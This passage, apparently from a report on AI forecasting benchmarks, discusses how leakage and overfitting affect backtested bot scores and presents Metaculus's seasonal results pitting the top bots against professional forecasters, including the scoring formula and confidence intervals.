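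The two sides are mostly talking about different claims. The objection is convincing against the claim that an agent matches the best human forecasters, because that claim depends on the absolute score, and a little leakage or generous recalibration can create a lead of 0.002 or 0.003. It has less force against the claim that one version of an agent beats another, because that comparison is still sound if any error affects both versions about equally.

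Overfitting still affects a comparison between two versions, because it favours the one the team tuned. Even the critics recommend testing on past questions with a strict cutoff, and they note that several bots developed this way did well on live questions. They also note that hobbyists who skip such tests have stayed competitive, and they list as an open question how closely the gap between two bots on past questions matches their gap on live ones. FutureSearch's evidence about rankings does not settle this, since two tests can rank several models in the same order and still give different results for a gap as small as 0.005.

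### Bots against professional forecasters

The most careful live comparison with people is Metaculus's seasonal match between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. Metaculus combines each side's forecasts into one and scores the bots' team on each question as

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. If the professionals gave it 80% and the bots 79%, the bots score about −1.25. If the bots gave it 65.5%, they score −20.

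Picking the ten best bots after the fact would flatter them, so Metaculus in effect uses a held-back set. In spring 2026 it chose the team by its results on questions that the professionals did not answer, and then measured it on the 99 that both sides had answered. These are the results so far:

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
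| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The last interval follows from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports. It is wider than the spring interval, so the summer result is weaker evidence on whether the two teams are equal, even though the summer score is closer to zero. The change between the two seasons could easily be chance (p = 0.784), but the improvement since the second quarter of 2025 is far too large to be chance.

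The professionals still do better as individuals. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. Most bots are also much weaker than the best ones. Wilson's combined team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08.

These results answer part of the Forum's objection, because they show bots close to expert level on questions that nobody could have leaked or tuned against. But they come from teams of bots, so they do not confirm any single system's score on past questions. They are also not yet precise enough to show whether the bots or the professionals are ahead. Narrowing the margin of error to 2 points would take 300 to 1,000 shared questions, depending on whether the scores vary as they did in spring or in summer. At a hundred questions a season and three seasons a year, that is one to three years, during which both the bots and the professionals will have changed.
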